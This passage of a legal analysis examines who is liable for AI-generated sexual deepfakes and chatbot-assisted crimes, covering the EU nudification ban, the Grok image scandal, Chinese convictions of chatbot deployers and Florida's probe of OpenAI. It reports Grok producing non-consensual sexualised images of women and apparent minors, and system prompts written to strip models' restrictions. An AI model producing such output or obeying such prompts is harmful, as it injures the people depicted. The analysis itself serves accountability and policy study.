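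Deployers break the rule only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. A design studio, for example, can lawfully use a model with no filters to draw landscapes. A man who uses AI at home to turn a colleague's photograph into a nude image is not a deployer under the Act, so he can be punished only under national criminal law.

Realistic nudity remains lawful with consent, but a system intended to produce it must include a way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. The recitals also exclude cartoonish pictures, clothing try-on apps that do not expose intimate parts, and exceptional medical uses from the ban. The European rule is more lenient than section 99 toward the company serving adult performers, because it does not prohibit a system that works only with proven consent.

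### Fines instead of convictions

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure is the limit for large companies, so one with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the lower figure is the limit for small and medium-sized companies. A nudification business with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000, which is less than a month's sales. If its owner put the chance of a fine at one in four, the expected penalty would be no more than €35,000. The lower limit makes sense for a start-up that misjudged its filters, but little sense for a small firm whose entire business is unlawful.

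These fines are administrative, so a regulator can investigate, find a breach and set the fine itself, and the company can then challenge the decision in court. In a criminal case, prosecutors must persuade an independent court before anyone is punished. When the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, handles a case, it must first send the company its preliminary findings and let it see the file. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The procedure cannot lead to prison or a criminal record. The regulator also does not have to show that an individual manager had a guilty mind, which is a large advantage when knowledge is scattered across a big firm.

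The two kinds of penalty are not fully separate. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union accept that some national penalties for breaking the ban may be criminal in nature. Member states can also still prosecute under ordinary criminal law, but they must respect the rule against punishing someone twice for the same conduct.

Regulators may have more useful powers than fines against a small operator. The AI Office can order a company to correct a breach and impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover until it complies. The office supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and national authorities supervise most others. A national authority would therefore usually handle a typical nudification app built on somebody else's model. Victims and organisations can complain to the authorities or, according to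 the European Commission, go directly to court.

### Four invented suppliers

The two laws lead to different results for four hypothetical suppliers. The table shows the likely results, since courts have not yet settled what the main terms mean.

| Supplier | Section 99, England and Wales | EU prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| App advertised for undressing photographs | Guilty | Prohibited because of its purpose |
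| General image model on the developer's own website | Usually outside the offence | Prohibited if safeguards are inadequate |
| Open-weight image model | Usually outside the offence | Uncertain |
| Hobbyist's free add-on for making nudes | Guilty | Probably outside the ban |

An undressing app is a straightforward legal case, whoever built the model behind it. Its advertising shows what it is for, and its owner could hardly prove that they took all reasonable steps to stop its main use.

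The English and European rules differ most for a general image model. Suppose the developer advertises it for posters and product photographs, but it will also undress a stranger if a user asks. A reasonable person would probably not conclude that the developer supplied it for making intimate images, so the English offence would not apply, however weak the filters were. The developer might lose that protection by adding a feature for sexual images, or perhaps by ignoring months of complaints, because the test covers all the circumstances. Filters are central to the European rule, and a developer that leaves them out can face a fine of hundreds of millions of euros even if it advertises only legitimate uses. The EU ban therefore gives a large company with a general-purpose system a much stronger reason to invest in safeguards.

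The developer of an open-weight model can remove nude images from the training data, but it cannot supervise anyone's use after release. The AI Act's exemption for open-source software does not extend to prohibited practices. The developer would do better to argue that the ban covers AI systems and a bare file of model parameters is only a component of one, or that users had to make a "significant technical modification" before the model produced the forbidden pictures. Weeks of retraining on pornography would probably count as significant, but deleting one line of code that switches on a filter probably would not. The recitals also allow regulators to consider an open-source release when deciding what corrective measures are reasonable.

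AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German group that campaigns on automated decision-making, argued that open-source providers should not be liable when other people misuse their systems or break through their safeguards, as long as the providers take appropriate precautions and the systems do not explicitly facilitate sexual deepfakes. The final text gives providers only part of this protection, because they must still anticipate foreseeable ways around their safeguards, except those that require significant technical changes.

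A hobbyist trains a small add-on file for an open-weight model on nude photographs and posts it free so that others can digitally undress people on their own computers. In England he has made "information in electronic form" that facilitates the creation of intimate images, and he could go to prison even though he earned nothing. If he built the file to create abuse images of children, section 72 would apply once in force, and anyone who knowingly downloaded it would also be at risk of prosecution. The EU ban is weaker here because the AI Act defines placing a product on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and a small add-on may not be an AI system at all. National criminal law would have to cover the conduct that the ban does not.

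### App stores, payment firms and lawsuits

Civil lawsuits against these services started before either law. In August 2024 San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification websites under California's unfair competition law. His office said that people had visited the sites more than 200 million times in the first half of that year. By June 2025, according to the office, ten of them were offline or no longer accessible in California. Most criminal cases against individual users could not restrict access to such popular sites that quickly. But a site that blocks Californians can still serve everyone else, and these operators keep spare domains to reopen under another name. The number of closed sites is therefore a poor measure of how many people stopped using such tools.

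Meta had a narrower aim when it sued Joy Timeline HK in Hong Kong in June 2025. It wanted to stop the company advertising its CrushAI nudification apps on Facebook and Instagram, and accused it of repeatedly evading the checks on adverts. Winning would keep the adverts off Meta's services but would not shut down the apps. It also would not explain why Meta, which sells the advertising space, had accepted so many of these adverts before suing.

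On the first day of the EU ban, the European Commission requested information from Meta, Google's search engine, and the Apple and Google app stores under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission says that app stores are often the main route to nudification apps. It asked whether the companies had assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and how they stop users, including children, from downloading illegal apps. A request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law. But pressure on two app stores could affect far more users than a fine on one developer, and the stores are much easier to find than a developer who operates under several names.

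Section 99 also gives app stores a reason to act. A store might claim the protection for companies that host a user's files, which depends on not knowing what the app is. Apple and Google review apps before listing them, so a store that has approved one with an explicit description and sample pictures of undressed people would struggle to argue that it didn't know.

Payment firms face less legal risk. A company that processes subscriptions to an undressing app does not make, supply or offer the tool, so it would usually commit a crime only if it intentionally helped the operator. It is also not the app's provider under the EU ban. Neither law requires payment firms to cut these services off, although a commercial service loses much of its income when it can no longer take card payments, even if it keeps changing its web address.

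## Grok: a general-purpose system misused on a large scale

Grok, a chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions, writes code and edits pictures. It has an account on X, Musk's social network, and replies publicly to people who mention it. In the nine days from 31 December 2025, the account posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, many made from photographs of real people who had not consented. The same corporate group trained the model, ran the account and owned the platform.

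### From the editing feature to the restrictions

xAI had allowed sexual content for some time. In August 2025 it added a "Spicy Mode" to Grok's website that could generate full nudity, according to the research group AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). During December, users of X increasingly asked the Grok account to undress people. On 28 December the account posted an apology for sexualised images of two girls who looked between 12 and 16. xAI's staff need not have written it, so it is weak evidence of what they knew by then.

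On 29 December, X offered users a feature for altering real photographs, The Independent reported. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surged. Users could get such an image with plain instructions. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) describes teenagers who posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for something harmless, such as a ballerina costume. Other users then asked Grok to show the same girl in a tiny bikini, and it did.

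The company at first maintained that users were responsible. On 3 January Musk said that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. xAI's terms of service also made users responsible for what they generated.

On 8 or 9 January (reports differ), X limited the Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers. This was consistent with Musk's position, because payment details help to identify an offender afterwards but do not stop the image from being made. Fortune (2026) reported that a spokesperson for the British prime minister said the change had turned the making of unlawful images into "a premium service". The standalone Grok app remained free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

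On 14 January, X went further and said the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing for anyone, including subscribers. According to the statement quoted by DW, it would also "geoblock" the generation of such images, refusing requests from places where they are illegal.

### How many images

The two main estimates come from the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes both. AI Forensics published a smaller study earlier.

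| Study | Period | Images examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000, not a random sample | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| New York Times | Total for 31 December to 8 January; images from 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | At least 41% sexualised women, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000, chosen at random | 65% sexualised men, women or children, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |

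The Center's sampling error is small. It counted 12,995 sexualised images in its sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. For a random sample of that size, the 95% margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points either way, or about 30,000 images. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is much less precise because it is based on only 101 pictures. The same calculation gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

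Classification errors are probably a bigger problem. All three studies used AI models to sort the images. The Times journalists checked a selection by hand, and Bouchaud checked 100 images, which can confirm a share only to within about ten percentage points.

None of these figures is a count of crimes. The Center treated swimwear as sexual, so its total could include pictures that women requested of themselves in bikinis. A researcher at Trinity College Dublin looked more directly at consent and found that nearly three-quarters of roughly 500 sampled posts asked for non-consensual images of real women or minors, The Guardian reported. Some pictures made without consent may still have been lawful, because many laws cover only sexually explicit material.

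### What changed after each restriction

The Grok account had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's bikini picture, so output rose about fourteenfold. The subscribers-only rule then reduced output significantly, according to Conger and colleagues. AI Forensics found that verified users, who mostly pay for their status, had made 22% of the images before the rule and virtually all afterwards. If those users had continued at the same rate and nobody had subscribed to regain access, the number of images would have fallen by about 78%.

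The share of images showing people in minimal clothing also fell, from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. A subscription rule would not explain this drop unless paying users wanted very different pictures. The ban on revealing edits would not explain it either, because X announced the ban only at the end of that period. Most likely, xAI or X had already tightened the filters without saying so. CP24's *Elon Musk's Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (2026) reports that Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, noticed Grok answering fewer image requests, even from premium users, and sometimes describing a scene instead of drawing it.

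By 22 January the account largely ignored requests for bikinis, but it still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not cover Grok's app and website. AI Forensics analysed about 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Many older pictures also stayed online. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

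Official pressure came before both announcements. French politicians complained to prosecutors on 2 January, and on 8 January the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok. Between the two announcements, Ofcom opened an investigation and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. California's attorney general began an inquiry on 14 January, the day of the second announcement. These events were too close together to show which of them influenced the company, or whether it was mainly worried about its reputation.

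The geoblocking is better evidence that the law had an effect, since X applied it only where the images were illegal. TechSpot (2026) reported that X said it was blocking the images in the United Kingdom to comply with the ban on creating non-consensual deepfakes. That offence did not take effect until 6 February. It is aimed at individual users, but it appears to have changed what a deployer offered all its UK customers before police could charge anyone with it.

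The figures do not measure how many fewer people became victims. Interest in the bikini requests might have faded anyway, and some users may have moved to Grok's website or to other tools. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined the period in 2025 after the deepfake forum MrDeepfakes closed and the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Posts on a 4chan request board rose above the level predicted from other boards, and 86% of the posts sampled asked for sexual fakes. The evidence is modest (p = 0.10), but it is a reason not to treat a fall on X as an equal fall in abuse overall.

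### The Paris investigation

The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit had been investigating X since January 2025, long before the sexual deepfakes spread. A French lawmaker had complained that biased algorithms were distorting how the platform worked. Prosecutors widened the case after Grok produced Holocaust denial, which is a crime in France, and again after complaints about the deepfakes. Spreading such a deepfake carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*.

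On 3 February 2026, investigators searched X's Paris offices. Prosecutors said they aimed to make the platform comply with French law, Corbet (2026) reported in *Paris prosecutors raid X offices*. They invited Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive until July 2025, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, but neither attended.

The case then became a judicial investigation, in which independent judges take over from prosecutors. On 7 May the prosecutor's office announced that it had asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). French judges can do so only if there is serious or consistent evidence that a suspect took part in an offence. Formal investigation is not a conviction or a decision to hold a trial. If the suspects ignore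 a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation.

The prosecutors' request lists nine alleged offences, which concern different parts of the business:

- **Grok's output:** the sexual deepfakes and the denial of crimes against humanity.
- **X as a platform:** the alleged manipulation of its algorithms and of a data-processing system.
- **Possibly both:** complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of children. Washington Examiner's *French authorities elevate Musk and X investigation to criminal inquiry* (2026) links this accusation to Grok, while Davies (2026), in *Elon Musk faces criminal probe in France*, describes it as concerning abuse images on the platform.

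Complicity, the French form of accomplice liability, covers anyone who knowingly helps another person prepare or commit an offence, and anyone who provokes an offence or gives instructions for it (Article 121-7 of the French Penal Code). An accomplice faces the same penalties as the main offender. Prosecutors must show that the helper knew about the offence, but not that the helper wanted it to succeed. In a 2021 case against the cement company Lafarge, which had allegedly paid armed groups in Syria, France's highest court held that a company could be an accomplice to crimes against humanity without sharing the perpetrators' aims. US federal law generally requires prosecutors to show that the helper meant the crime to succeed, so the French rule is easier to apply to a technology company.

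Prosecutors must still identify an offence by a user, a contribution by the company, and a person acting for the company who knew enough. Musk's warning of 3 January could help them show that he was aware of illegal use by then. His lawyers could answer that a general warning does not prove knowledge of any particular offence, and that X restricted the tool within a week.

In March, French prosecutors also told American authorities that someone may have orchestrated the controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before a planned stock market listing, according to *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk* (Petrequin, 2026). Evidence of such a plan would make it much easier to prove intent rather than indifference, but prosecutors have published none.

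X has denied wrongdoing and called the search "politicized" and "abusive" (Turki, 2026, *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X*). Musk calls the case politically motivated. The US Justice Department reportedly refused to help the French, accusing them of using a prosecution to regulate an American business. Internal messages may be the best evidence of what managers knew, and French judges will find it harder to obtain them from the United States without that help.

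Musk does not appear to have been under formal investigation by late August. *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026) reported then that Johanna Brousse, head of the cybercrime unit, was calling for him to be placed under formal investigation in a forthcoming book. French magistrates were also considering whether to treat X as a co-author of its users' offences instead of a host, according to press reports summarised in *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X* (Godard, 2026). Hosts have legal protection as long as they play no active part in the content. X has a weaker claim to this protection for pictures that Grok generated and posted than for pictures that users uploaded.

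### Regulators and state lawsuits

The European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act in January 2026 and had reached no outcome by 3 December, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). The EU had already fined X €120 million, but for other breaches. In Britain, Ofcom (2026) published an update on its investigation in October, and the data protection regulator began a separate inquiry in February.

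On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon became the first US states to sue over Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). They rely on consumer protection law, so they need not prove that the company was an accomplice to anyone's crime. Virginia alleges that the companies misled the public about their safeguards, including in the January announcements, and that the subscription rule merely made the images profitable. It is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation (OPB, 2026, *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers*). The total will depend heavily on whether the court counts violations by image, customer or misleading statement.

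### One group as developer and deployer

xAI already owned X when the requests surged, and Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Separate companies could have blamed each other for the images, but Musk's group controlled the training, the instructions to the model, the user accounts and the publication of each picture.

Virginia's complaint says that the published instructions told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a child. The group could have rewritten those instructions without retraining the model, and it could also have acted on what users typed. In a test described by LexisNexis, a reporter uploaded a photograph of a male colleague, said that the man definitely did not consent, and asked for a humiliating picture, and Grok made two. Consent is difficult to judge from a photograph alone, but that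 does not excuse this result, because the reporter had told Grok there was none.

European regulation still separates the two roles. The Digital Services Act covers X as a platform, while the AI Act covers Grok as a model. X never assessed Grok in its three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act. Vergnolle argues that it should have, because Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. AI Forensics warns that the corporate group behind X and Grok can tighten the rules on X while leaving the same capabilities available on a website that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover, which is largely what happened in January.

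Users remain responsible for their own requests. In July 2026 xAI sued a 67-year-old man in Texas, accusing him of using Grok to sexualise images of adults and children, according to 24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI* (2026). Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reported that he had allegedly bypassed Grok's safeguards. The company can therefore identify at least some offenders, and its records could help police do so. But the 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample alone came from about 8,500 users. Prosecuting even a small fraction of them would take years, whereas the xAI group sharply reduced the share of revealing images on X within two weeks.

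## Prosecuting the company behind a chatbot

French magistrates are still investigating whether Grok's owners are complicit in their users' crimes, but Chinese courts have already imprisoned people for what a chatbot wrote. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted two people behind AlienChat, an AI companion app, over customers' private sexual conversations with it. Florida prosecutors are investigating OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, over a mass shooting whose accused gunman had consulted the chatbot. The AlienChat defendants wrote instructions for their chatbot that invited the unlawful output, but no comparable evidence against OpenAI is public.

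### AlienChat

AlienChat offered young people companionship and emotional support from AI characters. The two defendants were deployers, although news reports call them AI developers. They connected their app to a foreign model and wrote its system prompt, but did not train a model. By April 2024 the app had more than 116,000 users, including 24,000 who paid, and had collected over 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000) in fees, according to *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (Cao, 2026). That month users reported the app to the authorities, and police arrested both defendants.

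The system prompt was the most damaging evidence. The trial court quoted one phrase that permitted explicit sexual content and another that let the model disregard morality and the law, as Zhang (2026) reported in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*. Zhou Xiaoyang, a defence lawyer, said his client had edited the prompt only to make the characters more intelligent and better at meeting users' emotional needs. But Zhou also confirmed that the prompt described explicit sexual content as "expected", according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*. The court found that the defendants had changed the prompt repeatedly to make sexual conversations flow more smoothly. Their review system checked only the characters' backgrounds, not users' messages or the model's answers.

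Investigators took a random sample of 150 paying users and examined 12,495 segments of their chats. They classed 3,618 segments (29%) as obscene, and 141 of the 150 users had at least one. This implies that roughly 89% to 97% of all paying users received obscene text. The estimate does not cover the roughly 92,000 people who did not pay. The defence could point out that 71% of the segments were not obscene, so customers evidently used the app for other things too.

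The main dispute on appeal was what had caused the output. The trial court had concluded that the model would not have kept producing obscene text without the changes to the prompt. Zhou said that foreign models of the time tended to produce sexual replies anyway, and users testified that they had led the chats in that direction. He asked for an experiment to test whether the same prompts would necessarily produce pornography. They almost certainly would not, since a language model can answer the same message differently each time. A more informative experiment would be to send the model the same user messages many times, with and without the disputed lines, and compare how often it wrote something obscene.

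The appeal judges adjourned the first hearing, on 14 January 2026, to consider whether experts should explain the technology. They held a second hearing in May and gave their final judgment on 3 December, according to Liu (2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*. They left the sentences at four years for one defendant and 18 months for the other. They changed the offence from producing obscene material for profit to producing and disseminating it, but this did not require new sentences because Article 363 of China's Criminal Law sets the same penalties for both.

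Officials disagreed from the start about whether the offence was producing obscene text or disseminating it. Police detained one defendant for production, but prosecutors charged dissemination. The trial court chose production, accepting that private chats did not amount to dissemination. The final judgment may mean that sending obscene text separately to thousands of customers counts as dissemination, even if each customer sees only their own chat.

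The word "producing" matters more for AI companies, because a helper is normally guilty only if someone else commits the main offence. Prosecutors charged none of AlienChat's users. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, argued that developers at most help users to generate pornography, and questioned punishing the helpers when the users go free. The courts avoided this objection by treating the defendants as producers rather than helpers. The foreign company that supplied the model was not a defendant.

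The trial court relied partly on China's 2023 rules for generative AI services, which hold providers responsible for generated content as its producers. Regulators wrote those rules to make companies supervise their services, so using them to decide who had committed a crime was a considerable step. The defendants had launched their app before the rules appeared, but the court said they knew about the rules and still neither carried out the required security assessment nor registered with the cybersecurity authorities.

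The case seems to have made other Chinese companies more careful. The Star reports that some have blocked more words, strengthened their filters and invited users to try to get past them. Zhou argued that the authorities should have tried a warning or an order to correct the app before using criminal law. His argument is stronger here than it would be for a nudification app, because AlienChat's chats had no victim comparable to a woman in a sexual deepfake. China bans pornography even for consenting adults, while most Western countries allow adults to have sexual conversations with a chatbot.

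### Later Chinese convictions

A court in Yuyao, in Zhejiang province, has since convicted six people over a chatbot that also made pictures. Legal Daily's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) describes how Zheng, a leading AI programmer at a large games company, came across a foreign sex chatbot in 2024 and decided to build something similar. His group rewrote system prompts and used other techniques to get round a model's restrictions, then sold users credits for sexual chats and images. From January 2025 the service produced more than 370,000 still images but earned only $24,000. Examiners classed more than 9,000 of a random sample of 12,500 stills as obscene. The six prison sentences ranged from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none of the defendants appealed.

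The defendants pointed out that users had chosen the characters and typed the commands. The court replied that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantial control over the output. This reasoning is persuasive when a company has deliberately removed a model's restrictions. But the framework argument alone would apply to almost any chatbot, because every user acts within limits set by some company.

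One of the Yuyao judges also warned against counting images mechanically, since AI can easily produce them in bulk. Income does not seem to have affected the sentences much either. AlienChat earned about 21 times as much as Zheng's service, but the longest sentence in the AlienChat case was only two months longer than the longest in Yuyao.

Chinese users are more likely to be prosecuted if they sell what they generate. In another Zhejiang case, seven people were sentenced for selling obscene AI-generated pictures of anime characters, according to Sina's *用AI生成动漫角色淫秽图片售卖获利，陈某等7人获刑* (2026).

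### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University. Phoenix Ikner faces charges of murder and attempted murder, and prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty. A year later James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after prosecutors read Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT.

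In the hours and minutes before the attack, Ikner asked when the campus was busiest, how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to attract media attention, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*. Sheppard (2026), a defence lawyer, writes in *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?* that Ikner also asked how to use his gun and which ammunition to choose. A student could ask almost any one of these questions innocently, but together they look like planning for an attack.

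Uthmeier says the chatbot should not have given such specific information, and that OpenAI should at least have alerted the police to the questions. Failing to alert the police is an omission, so it can support a criminal charge only if some law required OpenAI to report.

The state's main theory relies on a Florida law that treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal, who is as guilty as the person who fires the gun. The Florida Attorney General's Office explained this law in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". But under Florida's standard jury instructions, even a person would have to have consciously intended the crime to happen, and a campus guide who tells a stranger when the student union is busiest has no such intention.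 Because ChatGPT is not a person, prosecutors would have to show that somebody who works for OpenAI had that intention.

OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman said that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available from public sources and did not encourage illegal activity, as Schneider (2026) reported in *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*. She also said the company had proactively shared information with law enforcement.

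Prosecutors demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats of harm and on reporting crimes to the police, covering March 2024 to April 2026. They also asked for organisation charts from three dates and a list of the employees working on ChatGPT. These records could identify who decided when the company would alert the police. Internal messages would be better evidence of what those people knew or wanted, but the published list of requested records does not include them.

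The attorney general's office later extended the investigation to the killing of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida. The suspect had allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body and whether neighbours could hear a gunshot. The investigation was still open in September 2026, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). Late that month, Rohrer's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026) still referred only to possible criminal charges.

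Florida has moved faster in the civil courts, where it can win without proving that anyone at OpenAI took part in a murder. It sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. In September, the state asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it had added safety measures, as Kveglis (2026) reported in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*.

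### Knowing about a crime and helping it

Just Security illustrates the American requirement of purposeful help with the prosecutions of Backpage and FedEx.

Backpage's staff removed explicit wording from prostitution adverts before publishing them, and taught advertisers how to get past the site's moderation. When its competitor Craigslist closed its adult section, Backpage pursued that section's customers. It also capped the number of reports it sent to the national centre for missing and exploited children. Two executives pleaded guilty, and in 2023 a jury convicted three more. Even on this evidence, the jurors did not agree on every charge, and they convicted one founder, Michael Lacey, only of money laundering.

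FedEx had delivered drugs for online pharmacies that sold them to anyone who filled in a questionnaire. Prosecutors alleged that two federal agencies and Congress had warned the company, and that it kept delivering even after some pharmacy owners were arrested. But FedEx gave the pharmacies the same service as its other customers. The judge doubted that prosecutors could prove intent, and he wanted to hear from two drug enforcement agents who had dealt with FedEx regularly but never told it to stop. The Justice Department dropped the charges four days into the trial, so the case set no precedent. UPS had already paid $40 million to settle similar allegations, which suggests that a company may pay a large sum even when a conviction is doubtful.

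The Supreme Court considered the same problem in a civil case, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for letting the group use their services. The justices unanimously rejected the claim. The companies allegedly knew that the group was using their platforms, but they treated it like any other user and had no particular connection with the attack. The Court held that liability required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and criminal courts are unlikely to accept less.

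Sheppard reaches a similar conclusion from *People v. Lauria*, a 1967 California case. Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. He charged them the normal price and gave them no special help, so the court held that he was not part of their crimes. But the court also suggested that knowledge alone might be enough if the crime were a serious felony, for example if an answering service knew it was taking calls about a ransom. This could help a prosecutor in a murder case, but only if someone at the company knew about the plan.

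The US Justice Department takes a similar view of intent. One of its senior officials, Matthew Galeotti, said in August 2025 that developers of "neutral tools" generally should not answer for other people's misuse if they have no criminal intent. That policy does not bind Florida's prosecutors. Some European laws, such as the French rule on complicity, are also less protective of companies. In Germany, prosecutors can charge technology companies that tolerate the use of their AI to make child abuse images, according to the University of Passau's *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?*

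### Recklessness as a separate route

Prosecutors can charge the company with a crime of its own, which avoids having to prove that it intended to help someone else commit one. In 1978 three teenagers died in Indiana when a van hit their Ford Pinto from behind and the car caught fire. The state charged Ford with reckless homicide, arguing that its executives had known the fuel tank was dangerous and had put savings first. The state did not need to prove that Ford wanted anyone to die, but the jury still acquitted the company. The maximum fine was $30,000, so Ford had more to fear from civil lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

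Prosecuting the company suits accidents better than deliberate misuse, because a killer's free decision can break the legal chain of causation between a product and a death. A court is less likely to find that the chain was broken if that decision was exactly the risk the company had ignored.

The table applies both routes to the two chatbot cases, as if American law governed AlienChat too.

| What prosecutors must prove | AlienChat | OpenAI and the Florida State shooting |
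|---|---|---|
| A crime by the user (accomplice route) | Usually none, if an adult chats in private | Murder, if a jury convicts the gunman |
| Purposeful help (accomplice route) | Strong evidence that the defendants wanted sexual output | No public evidence |
| Conscious disregard of a serious risk (recklessness route) | Easy to show for sexual output, but no death or injury to charge | Depends on what staff knew and which safeguards they rejected |
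| Causation (both routes) | Disputed, but the prompt invited the output | Difficult, because the gunman chose to shoot and could have found the information elsewhere |

Much as Backpage did with prostitution adverts, the AlienChat defendants adapted their product for sexual chat and promoted the result. American prosecutors would still be unable to point to a crime by a user that the defendants had assisted. If the prompt had told the model to help people plan burglaries, and a customer had then committed one, the case for accomplice liability would be strong.

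OpenAI's position is closer to FedEx's. ChatGPT is a general-purpose system that people overwhelmingly use lawfully, and it answered Ikner as it might have answered anyone. Proof that an employee had read his messages would establish knowledge but not purpose.

Recklessness is probably the more promising route for Florida. Prosecutors would need to show that particular people at OpenAI knew before 17 April 2025 that ChatGPT was helping users plan attacks, and that they rejected workable safeguards. The killings at the University of South Florida happened later, so they cannot prove what anyone knew then. OpenAI could also argue that ChatGPT's answers made no difference. Investigators say the gun was a former service weapon of Ikner's stepmother, a sheriff's deputy. He could also have learned when the campus was busy by walking across it. That argument would be weaker if the logs contained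 practical advice that he could not easily have found elsewhere.

### Proposals to change the test

Sheppard accepts that current law gives prosecutors little basis for charging developers, and considers that inadequate. She suggests allowing prosecution when a chatbot has information that makes a serious crime highly foreseeable and still gives answers that clearly assist it. The chatbot's responses would take the place of a guilty mind. She leaves open who would be punished. If the company were punished, it could be guilty because of one conversation, however hard its staff had worked to prevent such answers, which would be close to strict liability.

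Uthmeier's proposal of 8 September 2026 has the same problem. It would allow criminal penalties against any company that owns, controls or distributes an AI system that participates in a crime. According to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*, it targets companies with "practical control" over design, training, deployment or safety settings, and the penalties could include fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and a suspension of business in Florida. When Uthmeier announced the proposal, his office had no bill to publish and did not specify what a company would have to know or intend. Lawmakers will not consider it before March 2027 unless there is a special session.

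The effect of such a law would depend mainly on what state of mind prosecutors had to prove, which is unspecified. If they had to prove that a company purposely helped a criminal, Florida could impose new penalties but could prosecute few additional defendants. If they had to prove nothing about intent or knowledge, a company with excellent filters could be convicted because one user in many millions got past them. Under this strict liability, companies would still have a reason to improve their filters, because better ones would prevent some crimes, but no company could be sure that it had done enough. A defence of taking all reasonable steps, like the one in Britain's ban on nudification tools, would give companies a clearer standard to meet. The law also needs to define "distributes", which might otherwise cover a website that hosts open-weight models and has no control over their safety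 settings.

Tennessee considered punishing developers before any crime took place. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026), as introduced, made it a Class A felony, which carries 15 to 60 years in prison in that state, to knowingly train AI to do any of eight things. Two of them were encouraging suicide and encouraging homicide. Others were much more ordinary:

- providing emotional support, including through open-ended conversations
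- acting as a companion
- simulating a human being in appearance, voice or other mannerisms

Under Tennessee's bill, prosecutors could have brought charges even if there was no victim and no user had committed a crime. An injured person could also have sued for either actual damages or a fixed $150,000, plus punitive damages, and a court could have ordered the company to retrain its model. The National Law Review objected in *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) that the bill would treat standard features of almost every major chatbot as felonies.

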